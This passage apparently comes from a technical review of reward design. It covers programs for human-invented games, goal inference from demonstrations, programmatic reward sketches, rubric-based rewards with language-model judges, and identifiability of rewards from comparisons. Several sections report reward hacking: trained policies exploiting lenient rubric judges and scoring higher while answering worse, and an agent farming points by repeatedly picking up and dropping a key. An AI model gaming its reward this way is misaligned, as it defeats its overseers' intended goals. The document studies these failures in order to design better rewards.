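The 42 who fell short don't show that the translations were wrong. Nobody paid them to play their games well, and the researchers had designed the interpreter to miss some events rather than count ones that hadn't happened. The successes aren't strong evidence that the translations were right, because a program that mistakes a dropped ball for a throw will still give the right answer whenever its inventor throws properly. The researchers would have needed recordings of people cheating, and the inventor's opinion of each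 attempt, to find that kind of error.

### A model that invents games

If people build goals from reusable parts, a computer that recombines the same parts should be able to invent goals that people find natural. Davidson and colleagues tested this using a model that combines a fitness function, which estimates how human-like a game is, and a search for games with high fitness.

The fitness function is a weighted sum:

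f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g)

Here g is a game's program, each φ is one of 89 features with a value between 0 and 1, and each θ is a learned weight. Some features describe the size of the program, and others check for redundant conditions or for rules that never affect the score. Two features estimate whether a game is physically possible by checking how many of its conditions participants met in the recordings.

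To learn the weights, the computer needed bad games as well as good ones. The researchers made these by damaging the real games. They deleted a random piece of a program and let the computer grow a random replacement that obeyed the grammar. The result might require the bin to be inside the ball. They did this 1,024 times for each of the 98 games, which gave 100,352 corrupted versions, and trained the function to give the real game a higher score than the corrupted ones:

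loss = − log [exp(f(real)) / (exp(f(real)) + Σ exp(f(corrupted)))]

If the sum contains only one corrupted game, the formula becomes −log σ(f(real) − f(corrupted)). This is the same loss that trains a neural reward model on a comparison, with the real game in place of the chosen clip.

The mathematics is almost identical, but a reward model scores behaviour, while the fitness function scores goals. No person compared the two games in a pair. The computer had damaged one of them, and that one was automatically labelled as worse. The function therefore learned what makes a goal look human-made, not which goal a particular person would prefer or which of two throws someone would like better. Davidson and colleagues suggest tuning it to individual participants' preferences as future work.

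The weights are easy to inspect. The feature with the largest positive weight measures how closely the program's short sequences of code resemble those in the real games. One of the most negative weights is on a feature for rules whose steps involve unrelated objects, such as a ball being held, then a block resting on the desk, then the bin turning upside down.

The researchers searched for games with an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites, which sorts games into niches and keeps the fittest one found in each. The 2,000 niches were defined by how many rules a game had, which of nine typical kinds of rule it used and whether it had a set-up. The search started from random programs, with no human games among them. At each step, the computer altered a stored game, for instance by swapping a piece of it with a piece of another game. It stored the new version if its niche was empty or held a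 less fit game.

After about six million attempts, all 2,000 niches were full. Of the games in them, 1,889 had a higher fitness than the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly half beat the median human game. Six million random programs drawn from the grammar filled only 251 niches, and their average fitness was about 15, compared with about 36 for human games.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When the search could no longer swap pieces between games, fitness fell sharply. This supports the claim that reuse helps, although the fitness function is the researchers' own measure. When they removed the two features for physical possibility, the share of invented games in which participants had at some point fulfilled every part fell from 76 to 29 percent. That drop is less informative, because the removed features and the test relied on the same recordings.

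Many of the invented games are sensible. In one, the player has 30 seconds to land dodgeballs on the top shelf. Others have rules that make sense separately but not together. One gives 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs also in the bin. Another rewards throwing balls but takes points away when they land in the bin.

### What the raters thought

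The 98 human games fell into only 47 of the 2,000 niches, so the researchers could compare 30 human games with the 30 invented games from the same niches and with 30 invented games from niches that no human game occupied. They asked 100 new participants to rate a selection of these games without telling them where each game came from. This produced 892 evaluations, each with seven ratings from 1 to 5.

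| Question | Human games | Invented, same niche | Invented, new niche | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 0.23 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 | 0.12 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 0.08 |
| Helpful for learning the controls | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Difficult (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 | 0.21 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 | 0.13 |
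| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 | 0.15 |

On all seven questions, the researchers found no significant difference between the human games and the invented games from the same niches. Raters found the games from new niches less human-like, harder to understand, and less fun to play or watch than the human games.

The invented games in the human niches differed from the human games they were paired with. Because a computer can run the programs, the researchers could check which recorded play fulfilled each game. The human game and its invented partner shared more than half of the relevant play in only 7 of the 30 pairs.

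But the raters agreed with each other very little. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value was 0.23. Ratings this noisy can easily hide a real difference, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the games were equally good.

The human-likeness result is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable gap between the human games and the invented games from the same niches. On the scale of the statistical model, the human games scored 0.20 higher, with a standard error of 0.27, so a true gap of about 0.7 would be consistent with the data. That is half the 1.40 gap between the human games and the games from new niches, which the raters clearly noticed. When the researchers adjusted for fitness, the human games' lead over the invented games from the same niches grew to 0.61, just short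 of statistical significance (P = 0.056).

GPT-4's rewriting may also have made the games harder to tell apart. Raters read its descriptions of the human games too, instead of the inventors' own words, and gave those games an average of only 2.81 for being human-like. The comparison with games from new niches also somewhat favored the model. The researchers started with 40 of these games but excluded the ten with the lowest fitness from the analysis, to reduce the effect of fitness differences on the comparison.

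The fitness function predicted some of the raters' judgements, although it was not trained on any ratings. Games with higher fitness were rated as more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative. The games with the highest fitness are mostly simple ball-throwing games, the most common kind in the data, so the function seems to score typical games higher.

There are also signs of overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of a general pattern. The researchers tested for it by setting 20 human games aside and training the fitness function on the other 78. The 20 games had an average fitness of 36.55, almost the same as the 36.58 for the training games, which suggests little overfitting. But the search guided by this function did slightly better than the original search, even when the original function gave the scores (36.44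 against 36.26), and training on fewer human games shouldn't normally help. The researchers suggest that this may have been chance, or that the smaller dataset pushed the function even further towards typical games. In the published version, they take the test as evidence of potential overfitting and of the limits of using one function for everybody.

### Working out a goal from a few shots

Finding the right program is harder when a person hasn't written down their goal and the computer has to infer it from their behaviour alone. Davidson, Todd and colleagues made a first attempt at this in 2025 in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*.

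They replaced the bedroom with a two-dimensional game similar to Angry Birds. The player chooses the power and angle of a shot, then watches the ball bounce off objects, ride on conveyor belts or vanish through portals. There are 100 settings for power and 360 for the angle, so a computer can simulate all 36,000 possible shots. That would be impossible in the bedroom, where a player makes a long series of choices.

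Participants invented goals for five levels, assigned points to particular outcomes, and then demonstrated each goal with at least six shots. One goal gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box. They produced 394 goals, four times as many as before.

Translating all the goals by hand would have been slow, so a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote a first draft of each program. Software checked that the draft was grammatical, and the researchers corrected it where necessary. They could also test the translations better than in the bedroom study, because participants had scored their own demonstrations. If a program gives a shot 10 points and the goal's inventor gave it 12, either the program or the inventor's score is wrong.

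Running a program on every possible shot also shows how forgiving the goal is. The researchers compared the points for the best shot with the average for shots of nearly the same power and angle. The larger the drop from the best shot to this average, the worse participants tended to score in their own demonstrations (a correlation of −0.52). Participants rated goals with a large drop as slightly harder after playing them, but not before. Running the program could therefore reveal a difficulty that the goal's inventor hadn't foreseen.

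To infer a goal, the method starts with a list of candidate programs and one participant's demonstrations, d₁, d₂ and so on. It treats all the candidates as equally likely at first. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of goal g after seeing the shots is then proportional to

P(d₁ | g) × P(d₂ | g) × P(d₃ | g) × …

Each factor is the probability that someone pursuing goal g would take that shot. To calculate it, the computer does the following:

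1. It runs the goal's program on all 36,000 shots to get a score for each.
2. It puts the scores on a common scale and blurs them slightly, so that a near miss gets some credit.
3. It converts the results into probabilities, so that shots with higher values are more likely.

The last step reuses the earlier choice formula. The set of options now contains every possible shot, and r is the blurred score from the program. A demonstration can therefore select a program just as it can train a network.

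Suppose we have two candidate goals, A and B, and three shots. The first two shots are each twice as likely under A as under B, and the third is equally likely under both. The shots favour A by 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 to 1. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now 80 percent.

Davidson and colleagues tested the method on 354 of the goals, leaving out those with too few demonstrations and those whose inventors had scored on no more than one shot. The computer had to pick the right goal from a set of two to eight that people had invented for the same level. It beat chance for every set size and, with four goals to choose from, in each of the ten versions of the levels. The researchers still describe the method as "far from perfect".

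One reason is that each shot reveals little about the goal. On goals that the researchers hadn't used to adjust it, the method gave a typical shot about 2.4 times the probability it would have if people shot at random. Six shots can still reveal a good deal, but similar shots often score well under rival goals for the same level, and a ball in the bin fits nearly all of those goals. The method also assumes that people are trying to score as highly as they can, but some may have missed, and others may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes.

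A better starting guess might help, since some goals are more natural than others before anyone takes a shot. The fitness function from the bedroom study measured how natural a goal was, and Davidson and colleagues had proposed using goal programs to form that guess, but the follow-up left this for later work. It also didn't address the much harder problem of finding a program without being given a list of candidates.

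Neither study involved learning a program from comparisons or training a neural reward model on the same material, so their results can't show that a program stores a goal better than a network does. One could test this in the launching game by training a network on a participant's six scored shots and checking how well it scores new ones. However, the program would have a large advantage because the researchers' list always included the right answer.

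## The case for written criteria judged by a language model

The programs for the bedroom games depend on a simulator that provides the exact position of every object and whether it is moving. A robot with a camera doesn't have this information, and nobody can write an exact test for whether a medical answer is safe. But people can often list what they want without being able to define each item. Someone choosing where a taxi should stop might ask for a spot near the door and out of the way, but be unable to say how near, or what counts as in the way.

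The mixed approach keeps the criteria as a readable list and uses a computer to learn the undefined parts from examples. In the most cautious version, a person writes the whole reward program except for the numbers, which the computer learns. Less cautious versions use neural networks to recognise objects in images or to decide whether a written answer meets a criterion.

### Programs with blanks for the numbers

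In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2022) let an engineer write a reward program with blanks in place of the numbers. They call this incomplete program a sketch, a term from research on automatic programming.

In one task, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. The game gives a reward only at the square, so the sketch adds shaping rewards for useful events, such as unlocking the door, and penalties for wasteful ones, such as dropping a key the agent still needs.

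A sensible sketch can still fail if its numbers are wrong. Suppose picking up the key earns 0.5 points, dropping it loses 0.2 and reaching the square earns 1. The agent gains 0.3 points each time it picks up the key and drops it again, so ten rounds earn three times as much as reaching the square. This is the same fault as in the CoastRunners lagoon. The engineer can rule it out with a constraint that the reward for picking up the key plus the (negative) reward for dropping it must not exceed zero. Another constraint is that no event may earn more than reaching the square.

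Many sets of numbers satisfy both constraints, and some are still bad. If closing the door costs too much, for example, a half-trained agent may learn to stay away from the door. Zhou and Li therefore fit the numbers to recordings of an expert doing the task:

1. Train an agent on the program with the current best numbers, and record what it does.
2. Train a neural network to tell the agent's recordings from the expert's.
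3. Move the numbers towards values that make high-scoring behaviour harder to tell apart from the expert's, with a penalty for breaking a constraint.
4. Repeat.

The neural network is only needed during fitting, and the result is an ordinary program that people can read.

One recording was enough for the key-and-door task. Two standard methods that learn from demonstrations with neural networks scored close to zero. On a harder maze with locked rooms and hidden keys, six recordings worked about as well as ten, but results dropped sharply with fewer. The fitted programs also worked in larger versions of each task. For instance, programs with numbers fitted in a two-room maze could be used to train agents to solve mazes with up to nine rooms.

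The comparison with neural networks favors the program, because the engineer had already specified in it which events matter, and the simulator reported each event without error. Zhou and Li acknowledge that writing the sketch takes human effort and leave reducing that effort to future work.

### Programs that use learned visual concepts

Modak, Patton and colleagues (2025), in *SYNAPSE*, extended the idea to camera images and personal taste. Their system learns what one particular person considers a good place for a robot to pull over in an emergency, for a driverless taxi to drop off a passenger, or for a car to park. It works as follows:

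1. The user drives the robot to a good spot with a joystick and explains the choice in words. They might say that it is on the pavement, far from people and cars, and not in anyone's way.
2. A language model, GPT-4, picks out the objects and the relations in this explanation. A vision network can find most objects from their names alone. If the system has no definition of a relation such as "far from", it asks the user to explain it.
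3. GPT-4 turns the explanation into a sketch: a spot is good if it is on the pavement and far from people and far from cars and not in the way. The distances are blank.
4. A solver fills in the distances that agree with as many of the user's demonstrations as possible.

If the user accepts spots 4 and 7 metres from the nearest car but rejects one at 2 metres, any cut-off between 2 and 4 metres fits those choices. People are bad at stating such numbers, so the method takes them from the demonstrations and takes only the structure of the rule from the user's words.

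Modak and colleagues tested the system on photographs of a university campus in which they had marked the good areas. The score is the area marked as good by both the researchers and the system, as a percentage of the area marked as good by either, so 100 means a perfect match. They compared the system with other methods, including neural networks trained directly on the labelled photographs.

| Task | SYNAPSE, familiar area | Best rival, familiar area | SYNAPSE, new area | Best rival, new area |
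|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 76.3 | 69.6 | 74.1 | 63.7 |
| Taxi drop-off | 80.2 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 64.0 |
| Parking | 66.9 | 65.7 | 62.8 | 52.8 |

The program's lead is larger in the new area, probably because "far from cars" means the same thing on any street, while a network trained on photographs can learn visual details specific to one neighbourhood.

For emergency stops, SYNAPSE used 29 demonstrations, while the trained models it was compared with used 224 images. With only 29 examples, two of the neural networks scored 53.8 and 65.7 on the full set of photographs, compared with 76.1 for SYNAPSE. But SYNAPSE's examples were more informative because each came with a spoken or written reason, and a reason like "far from cars" can rule out more wrong answers than dozens of unexplained pictures.

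The researchers also asked ten people to show the system how they like to lay a dinner table. Each person gave one demonstration for each of five sets of objects, then rated the system's arrangements of those sets and three new ones. The average rating was about 7.0 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for the best earlier method. Each person gave the highest ratings to arrangements from the program learned from their own demonstrations. Storing a separate goal for each person, instead of averaging them, is one way to handle the disagreement about taste that came up with the goldfish poem.

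SYNAPSE's programs are readable, but their accuracy depends on the networks that supply their facts. Using a different object detector lowered the score from 76.1 to 73.4, and replacing GPT-4 with another language model, PaLM 2, lowered it to 71.6. General-purpose vision models were so poor at recognising types of ground that the researchers had to train their own. Leaving out the questions to the user lowered the score more than either swap, to 64.1, which suggests that asking people what they mean by "close" works better than having a language model guess.

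### Marking answers against a rubric

A rubric is a looser kind of program, in which a language model acts as the judge of each criterion and simple arithmetic combines the marks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a language model on medical and scientific questions. They followed these steps:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria for that question. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
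2. The policy, a model with seven billion weights, writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. The computer combines these decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

The reward in step 4 is a weighted average:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the only criterion is one a program can check, the formula becomes an ordinary right-or-wrong test. A rubric can therefore include both criteria checked by code and criteria judged by a language model. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes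 work in which training on both exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones beat training on either alone.

The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall, but it slightly weakens the case for readability. People can still read the criteria, but the judge now decides how much each one counts inside a neural network, where people can't read that decision directly.

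The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. In one experiment, the researchers trained policies on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other conversations. The rubric-trained policies in this table learned from the judge's single rating:

| | Judge had no rubric | Judge had a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
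| Reference answer available | 31.7% | 35.9% |

The rubric and the reference answer help by similar amounts. Judging with a rubric written without a reference answer works barely better than judging with the reference answer and no rubric. So some of the benefit comes from expert information, whatever form it takes. Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8 percent, about the same as rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers.

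HealthBench favors this method because it also scores answers against rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing. The policies trained with rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent relative to policies trained with a judge that had no rubric. That gain is smaller than the one on HealthBench, but it is better evidence because the answers are either right or wrong.

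### One weight can change the winner

Gunjal and colleagues give a sample question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Three of the criteria in its rubric, with their original weights, are:

- The answer recommends about 150 units over the first four hours (weight 5).
- It explains why doctors should correct only part of the problem at first (weight 4).
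- It says what the patient's test result indicates (weight 2).

Suppose answer A recommends the right dose and says nothing else. Answer B explains the need for caution and interprets the test result, but never gives a dose.

| Weight on the dose | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/11 = 0.45 | 6/11 = 0.55 | B |
| 7 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 6/13 = 0.46 | A |

With the original weights, the answer that never says how much to give scores higher. Raising one weight from 5 to 7 reverses the ranking, although neither answer has changed and the judge has made no mistakes. (With the weights from the experiments, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the two answers would tie.)

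Supporters can fairly point out that the fault is visible. Anyone who thinks the dose should decide the winner can see why B won and work out that the weight must be above 6. A scalar reward model that preferred B would output only two numbers.

But choosing weights gets harder as the list grows. The full rubric for this question has five other positive criteria whose weights add up to 17, so the dose would need a weight above 17 to stop an answer from making up for its absence by meeting the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a failure in training on medical consultations to this kind of trade. After training, the policy covered more of the rubric but did worse than the untrained model on held-out criteria written by doctors. In one answer, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters of other text.

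The proposed remedy keeps the criteria but puts related ones into groups instead of summing their individual scores. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger a listed failure. This restores the "and" and "not" of a reward program, with a language model making the yes-or-no judgments.

However, weights can matter less than they seem to. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained policy's score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. A weight can decide which of two closely matched answers scores higher but still make little difference over thousands of questions, because good answers tend to meet most of the criteria anyway.

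### Getting the criteria from comparisons

People don't have to write the criteria themselves. A comparison contains evidence about why someone preferred one answer, and Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, try to turn this evidence into words:

1. A language model examines both answers in a pair on the qualities that matter for that request, such as accuracy or safety. It has to quote the passage behind each remark.
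2. A large language model uses these remarks to write a short rubric that explains why people preferred the chosen answer.
3. A language model judges the pair again using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if this judgement disagrees with the original preference.
4. A smaller model learns from the surviving examples to write rubrics for new pairs.
5. A judge uses each new rubric to pick the better answer.

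One pair in their study contains two summaries of a company's website. One is a short paragraph, and the other is a long document with headings and lists that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judge preferred the long one and praised its thoroughness. Given the generated rubric, which required a complete summary with no unrequested formatting, the judge chose the short one.

The researchers measured how often a judge model with eight billion weights agreed with the preferences in three benchmarks. It averaged 76.4 percent with no rubric, 79.0 with rubrics from a model trained to write them in one step, and 85.8 with rubrics based on the differences between the answers. Most of the improvement came from studying those differences first, since the one-step rubrics added only 2.6 points. The model that wrote the rubrics was trained on only 3,000 examples, and training on 1,000 worked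 almost as well.

Long rubrics also seem to contain many unnecessary criteria. Most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria, but deleting some of the criteria before training changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Liu and colleagues claim the best results of any reward model, but their comparison leaves out the strongest scalar models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer Skywork model of the same size, which scored 93.7 on RewardBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench, against 92.0 and 85.8 for Liu and colleagues' trained system. The version of Skywork that learned from 40 million pairs scored 93.5 on RM-Bench's hard cases, against 83.4 for Liu and colleagues' larger model. The rubric method's advantage is therefore that it needs few comparisons, and this advantage depends heavily on a model with 235 billion weights, which wrote the training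 rubrics.

It is also unclear how much control these rubrics give people. The system writes a new rubric for each pair after seeing both answers, so nobody can approve the standard in advance. Liu and colleagues tested only whether the judge picked the preferred answer. They didn't train a policy, and the earlier results on RewardBench 2 show that this kind of accuracy can be a weak predictor of a trained policy's quality.

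Written judgements are also slower than scalar scores, because the judge must generate hundreds of words. Wu and colleagues address this with a model that gives a quick verdict first and reasons at length only when its confidence is low. It was as accurate as reasoning at length about every pair, and generated 22.5 percent less text.

### How reliably a model applies a criterion

In practice, even a precise-looking criterion such as "recommends about 150 units over the first four hours" means whatever the judge accepts as meeting it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges differ in what they accept. The study is especially relevant because it shares a company, Scale AI, and an author, Gunjal, with *Rubrics as Rewards*.

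One study had several language models mark the same answers against the same rubrics, then compared their marks with the majority vote of three of the strongest models available.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
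| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the 2025 experiments, disagreed with the panel on about one in six medical criteria and one in four science criteria. It mostly erred by marking criteria as met when they weren't. Such mistakes are more harmful in training than overly strict ones, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. The panel also makes mistakes, but its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

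In about a third of the mistakes studied, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion, such as one that gave the dose but not the four hours. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied. In the rest, it accepted an answer that made a related point or was only on the right topic. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes during training as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

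A judge's explanation can also be wrong when its verdict is right. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the reasons language models gave for correct choices with the reasons people had given. They counted the reasons as flawed for 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44 percent of a seven-billion-weight judge's. In one example, the judge said that two answers about the French Revolution were both accurate and preferred the better organised one. The human reviewer had preferred the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors. These figures may be too high, since a good reason that the reviewer didn't mention could count as a flaw. Even so, they are a problem for anyone who treats the explanation as a record of how the judge decided.

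Defenders of rubrics can reasonably reply that better judges make far fewer mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics made judges of every size better at picking the answer doctors had approved, and helped the smallest models most. Wang and colleagues got more accurate judges by rewarding them for matching people's reasons as well as their choices. Separate criteria also make mistakes easier to find. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort the errors into types only because the judge had marked each criterion separately, and an engineer who knows that judges overlook one part of a two-part criterion can split it in two.

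### What good criteria leave out

Even a perfect judge can only score the criteria in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared its answers with the original model's. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without them.

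The trained policy's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 0.9 lower for factual correctness. This is probably because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6 percent was for checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

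No people took part in this comparison, so it shows that the rubrics conflicted with the judges' overall assessments, but not which was right. The researchers also ran each training set-up only once and didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. But the fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

Missing criteria are much easier to add to a list than to the weights of a network, but the evidence that adding them helps is disappointing so far. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics already included pitfalls, and removing these left the policy's score unchanged at 37.2 percent. The researchers suggest that a language model is bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. As another defence, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template.

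Some researchers doubt that criteria should be written as a list. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) found that the accuracy of a judge with eight billion weights fell from 57.0 to 50.6 percent on RewardBench 2 when it wrote its own rubrics first, and argues that lists of criteria can't express enough. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found even larger losses, of 10 to 16 points, when a model wrote the criteria without seeing any sample answers. But the refined rubrics in that paper did better than no rubric, so bad criteria may explain much of the losses.

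Who writes the criteria seems to matter more than how much computing time the judge uses. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges did worse with criteria they had written themselves than with criteria written by people, and extra computing time didn't close the gap. Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap between people's criteria and a language model's, but their model had a reference answer to work from. For a new question, somebody who knows the subject still has to supply either the criteria or a good answer.

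## What comparisons reveal about what a person wants

Neural reward models, reward programs and rubrics can all be learned from people's choices between two options. If those choices don't contain enough information about the goal, changing how the reward is represented can't supply the missing information.

Comparisons may not reveal what a person wants. Two different goals can lead to the same choices. People may also judge something other than the reward, disagree with each other, or be wrong about what they saw.

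### Different goals, same choices

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would distinguish it from every other. Identifying it exactly is often unnecessary, because many reward functions make the same policy best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore asked whether two reward functions that would produce the same data can still make different policies best. If they can't, choosing the best policy doesn't require knowing which of the two is correct.

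| Change to the reward | Can comparisons reveal it? | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to every step's reward | Not if the clips are equally long | Yes, if runs can differ in length |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Only if researchers know how error-prone the person is | No |
| Add a potential-based bonus | Short clips can, but complete runs from the same start can't | No |
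| Stretch some rewards but keep all clips in the same order | Not if people never make mistakes | Yes, if outcomes depend on chance |

Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy without changing which of two equally long clips a person is predicted to prefer, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a door. Adding 2 to every reward turns this into a gain of 1 point per step, so the best policy is now to stay away from the door forever. But two clips of three steps each both go up by 6 points, so the difference between them, and the predicted choice, stay the same. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that the standard method failed catastrophically in tasks like this unless they added a workaround.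 They suspect that this is partly why researchers often force every run to have the same length. Comparing clips of different lengths would expose the constant, because the longer clip gains more from it.

A potential-based bonus, the kind of shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged, turns the reward into

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the height on the hill of the position the agent leaves, Φ(s′) is the height of the one it reaches, and γ is the factor that shrinks later rewards. Over a complete run, the heights in the middle cancel out, so the bonus changes the totals of two runs from the same start by the same amount and doesn't affect anyone's choice between them. But a clip that stops halfway up the hill gains from the bonus, so short clips can reveal it.

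People's mistakes help show how much better one clip is than another. Someone who always picked the better clip would reveal only the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better clip 73 percent of the time when the rewards differ by 1 point and 99 percent of the time when they differ by 4.6 points, so how often people contradict themselves shows the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between clips of any length, would determine the reward of every event that can happen. The proof assumes that people make mistakes at exactly the rates the model predicts and that they judge every pair many times. Skalse and colleagues point out that neither is likely in practice.

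When outcomes depend on chance, it matters how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points, or a gamble with an equal chance of winning 11 points and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should take it. If the win were worth 9 points, the gamble would lose 0.5 points on average, and the agent should refuse. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so their answers don't show whether the agent should gamble.

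Comparisons do better than demonstrations when the agent later works somewhere new. Suppose a child's throws land in the bin half the time. A reward of 1 for each hit gives a throw an average value of 0.5, and so does a reward of 1 for each miss. Watching the child decide to throw can't show which reward is right, because both give every decision the same average value. With a ball that lands 90 percent of the time, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, and an agent that had wrongly learned the reward for misses would try to miss. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost completely unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. One comparison between a hit and a miss would have shown which reward was right. But comparisons can't determine the value of anything that never happened in the environment where people made them.

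When several rewards fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the architecture and training if the reward is a network, and on which candidates somebody listed if it is a program. The two versions of the rug-and-bin rule, for example, differ only when a player steps off the rug while the ball is in the air. If no clip shows this, comparisons can't distinguish the two versions, however many people answer. A reader of the program can at least see which version the computer picked and change it.

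### Judging the decision instead of the reward

So far we have assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues think this is often false. In their example, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, while another swerves away from a wall and scrapes it. Only the second car has lost any points, but most people would say it did better.

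They propose that people judge how well the agent decided. Their measure is regret, the amount of future reward that the agent gave up by not acting as well as possible. When outcomes don't depend on chance, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward available from a given position onwards.

Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step, so V(start) is −10. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in the other, three steps away.

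| | Rewards in the clip | Steps left at the end | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | 7 | −7 | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 |
| Three steps away from it | −3 | 13 | −13 | −10 − (−3 − 13) = 6 |

Both clips have the same total reward, so the usual model predicts that people choose between them at random. If the Bradley–Terry formula uses regret instead of total reward, it predicts that 99.8 percent of choices will favour the agent that walks towards the goal.

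Knox and colleagues also prove that if people did choose by regret, unlimited comparisons would always reveal the best policies. A clip in which every action is the best available has zero regret, and every other clip has more, so the clips that nobody ranks below any other are exactly those made up of best actions. These clips show the best actions in every position, which is enough to construct the best policies. This works even if people never make mistakes. The constant that caused trouble earlier now affects people's choices too, because it changes which actions are best.

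Choices based on total reward offer no such guarantee. Knox and colleagues give counterexamples for people who never make mistakes, for tasks that can end at different times, and for clips that last a single step. Comparisons of single-step clips contain no information about how much less a later reward should count.

The researchers ran an experiment because a proof about how people would ideally choose doesn't show how they actually choose. Subjects recruited online learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, the subjects compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 subjects.

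Regret predicted these choices modestly better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57 percent, while the total-reward model gave it 54. More direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip came from pairs with the same difference in total reward, where subjects still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

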